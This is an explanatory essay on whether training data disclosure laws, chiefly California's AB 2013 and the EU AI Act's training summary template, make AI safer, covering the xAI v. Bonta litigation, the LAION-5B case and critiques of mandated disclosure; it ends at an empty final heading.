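# Training data transparency laws and whether they make AI safer

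## What the laws require and how disclosure is meant to reduce harm

Training data transparency laws require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish information about the data used to train their models. Two of the most prominent are California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, and Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Both require developers to publish a training data summary, which describes the data in outline, but not the data themselves. Legislators hoped, among other things, that these rules would keep customers better informed and give authors stronger protection. Whether the summaries also make AI safer depends on how training works and what developers have to disclose.

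### How a model learns, and why developers keep the data secret

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The first and largest stage is pretraining, when the developer trains the model on an enormous body of mostly general material, such as web pages, books, computer code and images. At this stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions.

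Every piece of training data leaves some trace across the whole model. *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), a briefing for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares this process to digestion. A developer therefore cannot delete a book from a finished model the way one deletes a row from a spreadsheet. According to the briefing, removing data meant retraining the model from the start.

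Pretraining produces a model that can continue text plausibly but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets: example answers by paid writers, people's ratings of the model's own answers, and problems with checkable solutions. This training shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. "Fine-tuning", which appears in both laws, means further training of this kind on narrower data.

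Some of the material at either stage is synthetic data, which a computer generates, often by running another AI model. Developers use it when real data are scarce or sensitive, or to pass one model's abilities on to another, a technique called distillation. According to the committee's briefing, synthetic data may miss the variety of the real world or carry biases into the new model. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can also degrade, because errors accumulate from one generation to the next. In one experiment the briefing describes, the tenth model in such a series answered a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits.

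Developers have mostly disclosed little about their training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had built its dataset, citing competition and safety, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) records. The commercial concern is serious because much of what separates one developer's model from another's lies in the choice and cleaning of data. xAI, which makes the Grok models, told a federal court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

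Some companies also have a legal reason to keep their training data secret, since a published list of sources would help anyone suing them over it. The Senate committee's analysis quotes a 2023 investigation which concluded that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information and copyrighted work in it. Both committees also cite reporting by *The New York Times* that managers at Meta discussed gathering copyrighted material even if lawsuits followed, and that OpenAI transcribed YouTube videos for their text.

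### California's AB 2013

The act applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) for public use. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers can be individuals, partnerships, corporations, or state and local agencies, whether or not users pay. The act covers systems released since 1 January 2022. A developer must post its documentation before each new release and before any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the act has no size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download.

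The documentation goes on the developer's own website and must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points, meaning the types of label where the data carry labels and the "general characteristics" where they do not;
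5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, that is, data about groups of consumers with the identities taken out;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose;
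10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

A developer can satisfy much of this fairly thorough list while disclosing very little. Five of the topics (copyright, purchase, personal information, consumer information, synthetic data) require only a yes or no. For a model trained on a large part of the public web, the answers on copyright and personal information are yes, which an informed reader could have guessed.

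The legislature never defined "high-level summary". The phrase replaced a description of each dataset in the bill, as a concession, and it lets a developer describe all its datasets together. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the state's Attorney General had issued no guidance on how much detail the summary needs. The act also permits general ranges for dataset size without fixing any, so each developer picks its own, and it doesn't define "data point", which could mean a word, a page or a whole book.

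The act exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems built for national security, military or defence purposes that are available only to a federal body. It makes no exception for trade secrets. Sokhansanj observes that SB 53, another Californian AI law, lets developers redact them from what they publish.

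AB 2013 also sets no penalties of its own. The Assembly committee expected it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. A developer that publishes nothing, or too little, therefore still runs a legal risk.

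The duty to publish remains in force while xAI challenges the act in court. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend enforcement against the company. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the trade secret claim too abstract because xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that the free speech claim would eventually succeed. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would stop. The question was fair, because the act's list of required disclosures begins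 with the words "including, but not limited to".

### The EU's Article 53(1)(d) and its template

A single clause of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act exempts many open-source models from some other paperwork, but the exemption in the European Commission's *Article 53* does not cover the summary.

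The European Commission set out the details in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued on 24 July 2025 after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The template applies to every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training. It excludes documents that a model only looks up while in use, unless the model learns from them.

Section 1 of the form identifies the provider, the model and the date on which the model entered the EU market. The provider ticks which media the training data contain and, for each, one of three size ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of ten thousand, so two models in it may have been trained on very different amounts of text. The provider must also describe the types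 of content and the languages, and give the latest date of collection.

Section 2 deals with sources, and the Commission set a different level of detail for each kind.

| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each large one; a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | That it has such licences, and for which media | The licensors and the datasets |
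| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Web pages the provider scraped | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domains | The remaining domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services | The amount |
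| Synthetic data | The media; the names of marketed models that generated it; information about any unreleased ones | The amount and purpose |
| Anything else, such as digitised books or human feedback | A narrative description | Further detail |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data in the same medium used to train the model. Providers that scrape the web list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

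This is much more than California requires. A newspaper or a large forum has a decent chance of appearing on such a list, but a small website probably does not. For domains below the cutoff, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer enquiries from people with a legitimate interest. The ranking also covers only what the provider scraped itself or had others scrape on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relied on it gives the dataset's name and a link and need not list the domains inside.

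In Section 3, on data processing, providers describe how they respected rights holders' opt-outs from data mining and how they avoided or removed content that is illegal in the EU, especially child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The Commission expressly excluded the choices providers make when selecting data to improve a model's capabilities. The section also does not cover lawful content that could be dangerous, such as a chemistry paper that might help someone make a weapon.

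Most of the gaps in the form are there to protect trade secrets. The AI Act's preamble directs the Commission to take account of such secrets, and says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The template therefore does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, which is perhaps what competitors would most like to know, and information that safety researchers would also like to have.

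The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, they may say so and justify the gap. A provider that continues training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change it.

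Unlike California, the EU set a fine for violations. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach when setting the amount. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was used to train a model.

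### What each legislature wanted

The two laws resemble each other more in form than in purpose. California's is a consumer law. According to the legislature's floor analysis, as reported in Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), its goal is to let consumers compare competing systems and judge how much confidence to place in them. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, argued that consumer confidence had not kept pace with the industry's adoption of AI, and that building it had to start with training data. Judge Bernal also read the act as a consumer law, and found nothing in it to suggest that the legislature was trying to regulate what models produce.

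The EU's summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights. Under the preamble to the AI Act, it should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders". The European Commission's list of purposes begins with intellectual property, followed by personal data and consumer rights. The list then covers help for companies that build on a model and need to know how diverse its data are, freedom of research, and competition. The passage on research mentions studying the risks and harms associated with the data, which is about as close as the document comes to addressing the safety of models in general.

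Neither law is chiefly meant to prevent dangerous behaviour by models. The EU, at least, addresses that through other parts of the AI Act, which require providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risk, and require technical documentation that the AI Office can demand in confidence. It would be unfair to fault a summary designed to protect copyright for not preventing cyberattacks. But infringement, loss of privacy and discrimination are also harms, and a summary that reduced them would be useful. Advocates also defend these laws on broader grounds than the official ones, so this section considers how a summary could reduce harm of any kind.

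### From a published summary to less harm

A document on a website does nothing by itself. For it to lower anybody's risk, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The law requires the right information.
2. The developer gives that information truthfully.
3. Someone who is able to act on it reads and understands it.
4. That person acts, for instance by suing, complaining to a regulator, publishing a critique or buying from a competitor.
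5. The developer changes something in response, and the change lowers the likelihood or severity of harm.

LAION-5B is a collection of images gathered automatically from the web, which developers have commonly used for training. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in it that it suspected of being child sexual abuse material. If a developer now trained an image generator on an uncleaned copy, a disclosure rule would help only if it made the developer name the dataset and the developer did so honestly. A researcher who knew the Stanford work would then have to come across the name, see what it implied, and take the matter to a regulator or a newspaper. Finally, the developer would have to remove the images and retrain the model, because rewording the summary would end the embarrassment without changing the model.

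A developer that expects somebody to recognise a dataset's name may also clean the dataset before training begins, which brings the benefit without anyone having to complain. This works only if the developer believes the later steps would follow.

The chain draws on *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes three ways these laws fall short. The specification gap, at step 1, occurs when a law requires information that does not serve the law's goal. The enforcement gap, at step 2, occurs when nobody ensures that the disclosures are accurate. The impact gap, at steps 3 to 5, occurs when disclosed information does not lead to real change in what developers do or what the public understands. The chain separates these last three steps because they fail for different reasons. There may be no competent reader, a competent reader may have no power,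 or the developer may respond only for show.

The specification gap is the easiest to see from the laws' texts alone. Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation, which describes a dataset, from access, which lets outsiders examine it. The most limited form of access is a yes-or-no answer to whether a given item was in the training data. The summaries required by California and the EU are both documentation, so they don't give a photographer the yes-or-no answer she needs to find out whether a model was trained on her pictures. For her, disclosure fails at step 1 of the chain even if the developer is honest.

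### Assurance and safety

Assurance is people's confidence that a system is acceptably safe, whether or not that confidence is justified, while safety is an actual reduction in the likelihood or severity of harm. Irwin was describing assurance when she spoke of building consumer confidence, though her statement also allowed that reading a summary might leave a consumer less confident. Assurance is worth having when it matches how safe a system actually is, because people can then use good systems without worry and avoid bad ones.

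Trust in a model can also rise without the model becoming safer. A head teacher who is unsure about a chatbot for her pupils might feel reassured and sign the contract after reading the developer's training data summary, which accurately mentions licensed textbooks and a filter for illegal content. The model has not changed, so it is just as likely as before to give a distressed pupil dangerous advice. If the developer had published nothing and instead retrained the model to handle such conversations better, the pupils would have been safer, but the head teacher would have been no less doubtful.

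## The case for requiring developers to disclose training data

Supporters of these laws argue that people outside a company can't judge its models, challenge them in court or regulate them sensibly until they know what data they were trained on, and that most developers won't disclose this unless a law requires it. Few supporters claim that publishing a summary makes a model safer by itself.

### What a model's answers don't reveal

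In July 2026, a group of AI researchers filed a brief with the appeals court hearing xAI's case, together with the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. They argued that undisclosed data can hide problems which "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They were responding to the objection that outsiders could test the model instead.

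Supporters of disclosure give some convincing examples. If the training data included the questions from a standard test, a model may score well by remembering the answers, and the score alone won't reveal this. A model can also memorize a home address that goes unnoticed for years until someone happens to enter a prompt that makes the model output it. Another example is domain mismatch, where people use a model for something its training data barely covered, such as asking about a baby's fever when the medical texts were nearly all about adults. Testers find only the failures they think to check for, and they would know which ones to check for if they knew what was in the training data.

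A summary of the kind California requires helps with only some of this. Developers must disclose only whether the data includes personal information, and they need not mention test questions. The summary is most useful for spotting domain mismatch. For example, a hospital can check whether the summary for a medical chatbot lists any medical sources.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case, also argues that removing certain training data is "probably the best safeguard" against misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so without data transparency. This would improve safety in the strict sense. But AB 2013 only requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why, so a sentence about filtering harmful content would probably satisfy it. The EU template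 does not cover lawful but dangerous science. CAIDP's argument therefore supports a more demanding law better than it supports either existing one.

### Secrecy, and developers who publish anyway

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources and the share of training that each supplied, although it identified two of them only as Books1 and Books2. OpenAI gave no such list for GPT-4 in 2023. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model, in February 2023, named seven sources with percentages, but its paper on Llama 2 that July mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.

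Supporters conclude that developers won't disclose their training data voluntarily once money is at stake. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre, argued that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public gets to know about them.

Some smaller developers have continued to publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released Dolma, the full three-trillion-token dataset behind its first OLMo language models. It later added a tool that shows users where long passages of a model's answer appear word for word in the training data. Supporters argue that if a non-profit can publish everything, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can publish a summary.

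This answers the complaint that disclosure is too much work, but not the commercial objection, because the Allen Institute isn't trying to keep customers from its rivals. The Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* quotes a witness who asked legislators why the industry loudly announces every licensing deal if training data is such a secret. But a company that announces a deal has chosen what to reveal, and can keep the rest of its data secret.

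### Datasheets and nutrition labels

Researchers proposed documenting training data well before legislators did. *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018 by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, observed that every electronic component, however simple, comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics and recommended uses, while machine learning datasets came with nothing comparable. The paper proposed a long list of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who maintains it. Several of California's twelve topics closely match these questions.

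Sarah Holland, Kasia Chmielinski and others proposed a "dataset nutrition label" in the same year. Chmielinski was later the lead author of a documentation framework that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length in its case for AB 2013.

Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets for two groups: engineers choosing a dataset, who could read the datasheet and then open the dataset itself, and the dataset's creators, who would have to think about their data to fill it in. A legal duty to disclose could benefit creators in the same way, even if nobody read the disclosures. Many companies reportedly avoid documenting their data even internally, so a duty to publish might force them to examine it. How closely they examine it depends on how specific the questions are, and a pooled summary of all the datasets doesn't require much examination.

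In public, supporters mostly compare the law to food labelling. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), filed by a legal non-profit with 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison works well as a legal argument because American courts have long accepted such labels, but it is weaker as an argument about safety. People with nut allergies know how nuts affect them, while hardly anyone knows how a particular web archive changes a chatbot's behaviour. Food makers also list ingredients in order of weight, and regulators can test the food. Neither AI law requires a similar ordering for data.

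In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, LASST's lawyers also recall that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades and that General Motors spied on the car safety campaigner Ralph Nader (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026). These examples suggest that industry protests are poor evidence that a disclosure law is excessive. But their main example from medicine supports something stronger than disclosure. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Congress required companies to disclose side effects and to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it.

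### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Supporters' best example of a safety problem in training data is LAION-5B. LAION, a small German non-profit, extracted the dataset from Common Crawl and released it in 2022. It consisted of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, one of the first popular image generators, trained it on parts of the dataset.

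*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* describes how David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's dataset for child sexual abuse material in 2023. He couldn't download the pictures to check them, since possessing such images is a crime. LAION had scored each entry for how likely the image was to be unsafe, so Thiel ran the links from high-scoring entries through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. PhotoDNA finds only material that child protection bodies have already catalogued, so he also searched for entries that closely resembled the matches, used software trained to recognise new abuse images, and relied on outside organisations to verify candidates.

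Outside bodies had confirmed 1,008 of Thiel's 3,226 suspected entries. The true number was probably higher, because many of the links no longer worked. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the images came from well-known sites, including Reddit, Twitter, Blogspot, WordPress and mainstream pornography sites.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Stanford. The cleanup did not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a popular download site that same August, describing this as a planned retirement of old research models,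 but anyone could have downloaded a copy before then.

Outside scrutiny found a serious problem, and the organisation responsible fixed the dataset. It is much less clear that a training data summary would have led to the same result. An honest summary from 2022 would have described billions of captioned image links from Common Crawl, with a safety score for each. It would not have alarmed anyone, because LAION itself had not identified the abuse images, and the safety scores might have reassured readers. Thiel found the images because he could download the whole list and run tools on it. Whitmer and Rashkovich use this case to support AB 2013, and they acknowledge that the public knows about the images only because outside researchers could look inside the dataset. AB 2013 does not give outsiders that access.

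Disclosure helped in one respect. Stable Diffusion's developers had named their dataset, so it was immediately clear that Thiel's finding applied to their product. A company that had used the same links but described them as public internet data would have escaped notice. The EU template would require a provider to name LAION-5B if it counted as a large public dataset. In California, a developer may try to satisfy the law with a much vaguer description.

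The episode also gives developers a reason to keep their data private. LAION suffered for publishing its data, while companies with private image collections have never faced an inspection like Thiel's. Supporters can reasonably reply that this is why disclosure should be compulsory, but the law would need to require access to the data itself.

### How the California bill lost its detail

An earlier version of AB 2013 was closer to what a researcher would want than the final law. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) reproduces each version of the bill. Jacqui Irwin introduced it on 31 January 2024 with five questions about each dataset and one about synthetic data, then expanded it considerably in April. The version the governor signed on 28 September, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), is looser on nearly every point.

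| Topic | Bill of 22 April 2024 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | Each dataset | The datasets together |
| Number of data points | A number, or an estimate if the dataset keeps changing | General ranges allowed |
| Content | A definition of each category, with data format and sample values | Types of label, or "general characteristics" |
| Cleaning | A description of what the developer did, and why | Whether the developer did any, and why |
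| Merged datasets | The same disclosures for each original dataset | Nothing specific |
| Dates of use | First and last | First |
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI released since 2022 |

The first change, on 2 May, replaced "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". The Assembly committee feared that competitors might combine individually harmless facts to work out exactly what a developer had used. This is a sensible worry, but the same facts would have let safety researchers work it out too.

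The Senate made the remaining changes in June and August, and Senate staff wrote that the August amendments "relax the documentation requirements on developers". In return, most of the bill's opponents dropped their opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed eleven opposing organisations in June, and the Senate's list had three by 20 August. The Assembly, which had passed the earlier version by 56 votes to 8, accepted the final one by 75 to 0.

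The loss of the sample values was probably the worst for safety, because a few real entries from each category would have let outsiders see at least some of the data itself. The rule on merged datasets also mattered, because it would have required a developer that had merged LAION-5B into a larger collection to account for it separately.

Narrowing the act to generative AI also excluded some of the systems its supporters had cited. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had told the Assembly committee that disclosure would help root out datasets like that of Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs from social media. Clearview's product falls outside the act because it recognises faces and does not generate anything. The California Labor Federation had emphasised software that decides whom to hire, much of which is also excluded because it only ranks or scores people.

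### xAI v. Bonta

None of these concessions satisfied xAI, whose lawsuit against California Attorney General Rob Bonta contains the most developed case against disclosure. The company's main complaint is that a summary of data sources is of little use to someone choosing a chatbot but could show an engineer at a rival firm what to collect. In September 2026, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, Popular AI reports. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar point in 2024, when its lobbyist told legislators that the selection of data "is itself proprietary", according to KQED. The Chamber also doubted that disclosure would benefit the public, since training on certain data doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well at a particular task.

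The trade secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. As Sokhansanj explains, a trade secret can count as property if its secrecy gives it economic value and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Courts then ask whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI has a point here, because the act covers models released before the legislature passed it.

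But the claim also requires that complying would reveal something valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted fairly general summaries by January 2026. If the Attorney General accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal much. According to *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) by S.T.O.P., a campaign group that joined LASST's brief, xAI has published its own summary without apparent harm to its business.

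The free speech claim is the more dangerous one for the state. Under American law, making a company publish something counts as regulating its speech, so a court has to decide how good a reason the state needs. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three levels of review:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this, and it is the level xAI wants.
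- **Intermediate scrutiny.** This applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without going further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test.** Named after a 1985 case, it allows a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information if this reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass, and California wants this level.

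Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny in March 2026, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide which model to use. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. He might have been inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

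The judge also rejected xAI's argument that the law is too vague. The law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

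xAI had further argued that California was really trying to change what its models say, and quoted a passage about training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that these were the Labor Federation's words and not any legislator's. He was right about the passage. But the Senate committee's staff had also written, in their own voice, that transparency about training data helps to identify and reduce bias. This puts supporters in an awkward position, because the more they present the law as a way of making models better, the more they help xAI argue that the state is interfering with speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. It is good legal advice, but it steers them away from asking developers which parts of their data might be dangerous.

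Bernal also said the state could still lose if further evidence showed that high-level summaries are of limited use for important consumer decisions, or that the law goes further than it needs to. He noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a sufficient interest, and xAI built its appeal on this point. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued in its brief that curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that the judge had relied on mere speculation that the state might later prove a better one when he refused to block the law.

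California therefore faces a trade-off, because accepting vaguer summaries makes it easier to deny that they expose trade secrets but harder to show that they help consumers. LASST's coalition supported California by proposing further interests for the court to consider, including public health, privacy and the prevention of child sexual exploitation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* instead argues for relaxed review of any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products, because people need that information "as both consumers and citizens".

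The appeal, still undecided in late November 2026, concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Bernal has paused his proceedings while it is pending, so a final ruling on the constitutional claims will not come soon.

A broad ruling for xAI would affect far more than training data laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk. The first two require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, and these frameworks probably matter more for catastrophic risks than any data summary. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined LASST's brief, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low", but thought the consequences serious enough to justify fighting the case.

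### What supporters think a weak law is worth

Supporters defend even the weakened act as a start. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists, called it a "first stone" toward protection. CAIDP argues that accountability also needs independent evaluation and a way to act before harm occurs, and that neither can begin while companies hide all the relevant information. In *Sufficiently Detailed?* (2024), their proposal for the EU's form, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation argued that the summary should serve copyright holders and anyone else whose rights might be affected by training, including people whose personal data developers have used.

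There is some evidence that one published detail can lead to enforcement. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model mentioned Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint used that mention to link their books to the model. They lost the main claim in 2025, when a judge found on the evidence before him that Meta's training was fair use. But they would have had much less evidence to bring to court if the paper had not named Books3. Meta disclosed the name voluntarily, and a summary under AB 2013 might well have left it out.

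Oakland Privacy valued the bill partly because it expected the disclosures to help legislators decide which uses of data to forbid. It also expected them to expose companies that misused data. Both are plausible if the disclosures contain enough information. The group warned the Assembly committee that someone had to decide who the summaries were for. Engineers and scientists, it said, could use highly technical documents as a check on developers, but ordinary readers would need a prescribed format. Without one, the summaries would be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". The legislature did not prescribe a format, so each developer decides which readers to write for.

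## The case that mandated disclosure fails because people do not use it

Oakland Privacy's fear that ordinary readers would get nothing from the summaries is one instance of a broader complaint about disclosure laws. Omri Ben-Shahar, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, and Carl Schneider, who teaches law and medicine at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that these laws chronically fail, whether they concern loans, surgery or used cars, largely because people don't use the information. Their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

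They accept that information sometimes helps people decide. They object only to one technique, which is legally requiring a company or professional to give standard information to someone less expert in the hope that this person will choose better. They were not writing about AI, but a training data summary for people choosing a chatbot fits this description well.

### What has to go right

For mandated disclosure to work, lawmakers have to find a problem that needs regulating, judge correctly that information will solve it, and ask for the right facts in words that disclosers can follow. They usually start from what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its house to a bad loan. A single story is poor evidence of how often the problem occurs or whether more information would have prevented it. The abuse images in LAION-5B serve as a similar story in the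 debate over training data, although a summary of the training data would probably not have exposed them.

Wording the rule is also difficult. A precise list of facts requires a lot of foresight, while a general standard leaves disclosers unsure what to include. American doctors must tell patients what a reasonable person would consider important, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider ask what this means for aspirin, whose possible side effects include hepatitis, ulcers and life-threatening allergic reactions. They expect disclosers who fear enforcement to respond to vague rules by disclosing too much. California's requirement of a "high-level summary" is vague, but AI developers have secrets to protect, so they have more reason to disclose too little. The prediction of excessive disclosure therefore fits AI badly, although readers end up no better informed.

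Even willing disclosers struggle to work out what the law requires, collect information they may never have kept, update it and present it clearly. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics, under counting rules so intricate that one expert who audits campuses said she had never found a campus in full compliance. The act also makes conscientious colleges look bad, since a college that encourages students to report crimes will have more crimes to publish. An AI developer that searches its data carefully for personal information might look bad for the same reason.

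Organizations that do not want to disclose information can comply with a disclosure law while defeating its purpose. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might influence treatment, and many described the incentives as rewards for better care.

Even if lawmakers and disclosers both do their jobs well, readers still have to learn that the document exists, find it, read it, understand it and let it change a decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people don't want to make decisions this way. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of their book, describes a study they cite in which half the patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. Employees typically spent less than an hour deciding how to invest their retirement savings.

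### Too much in one document, and too many documents

Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe two ways that disclosures give readers too much information. One is overload, which happens within a single document. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and disclosures easily exceed this. The warnings that American police must give suspects before questioning them average 96 words, while the psychologist Richard Rogers put the limit of what people can take in at under 75.

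Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that plainer language, the obvious remedy, can do much. Technical terms express complicated ideas in a few words, so avoiding them makes a document longer. Most people would not understand "deduplicated web crawl" in a training data summary, and explaining it properly takes a paragraph.

Legislators consider each disclosure separately, but every new one competes for people's time with all the others and with everything else they would rather do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate this with an invented man named Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he encounters. He studies the warnings on his toaster and vitamins, the towing company's terms, the privacy notice at the pharmacy and the agreement for his daughter's football league, and falls asleep over his mortgage papers. According to Bubb, Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted 49 separate disclosure documents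 at a typical mortgage closing alone.

Each additional disclosure slightly reduces the attention people have for the rest, but legislators are unlikely to vote against a sensible rule about loans just because people already see too many warnings about food. Someone signing up for a chatbot already has terms of service and a privacy policy to read, and a training data summary on another page of the developer's website adds a third document.

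### Why legislators keep choosing it

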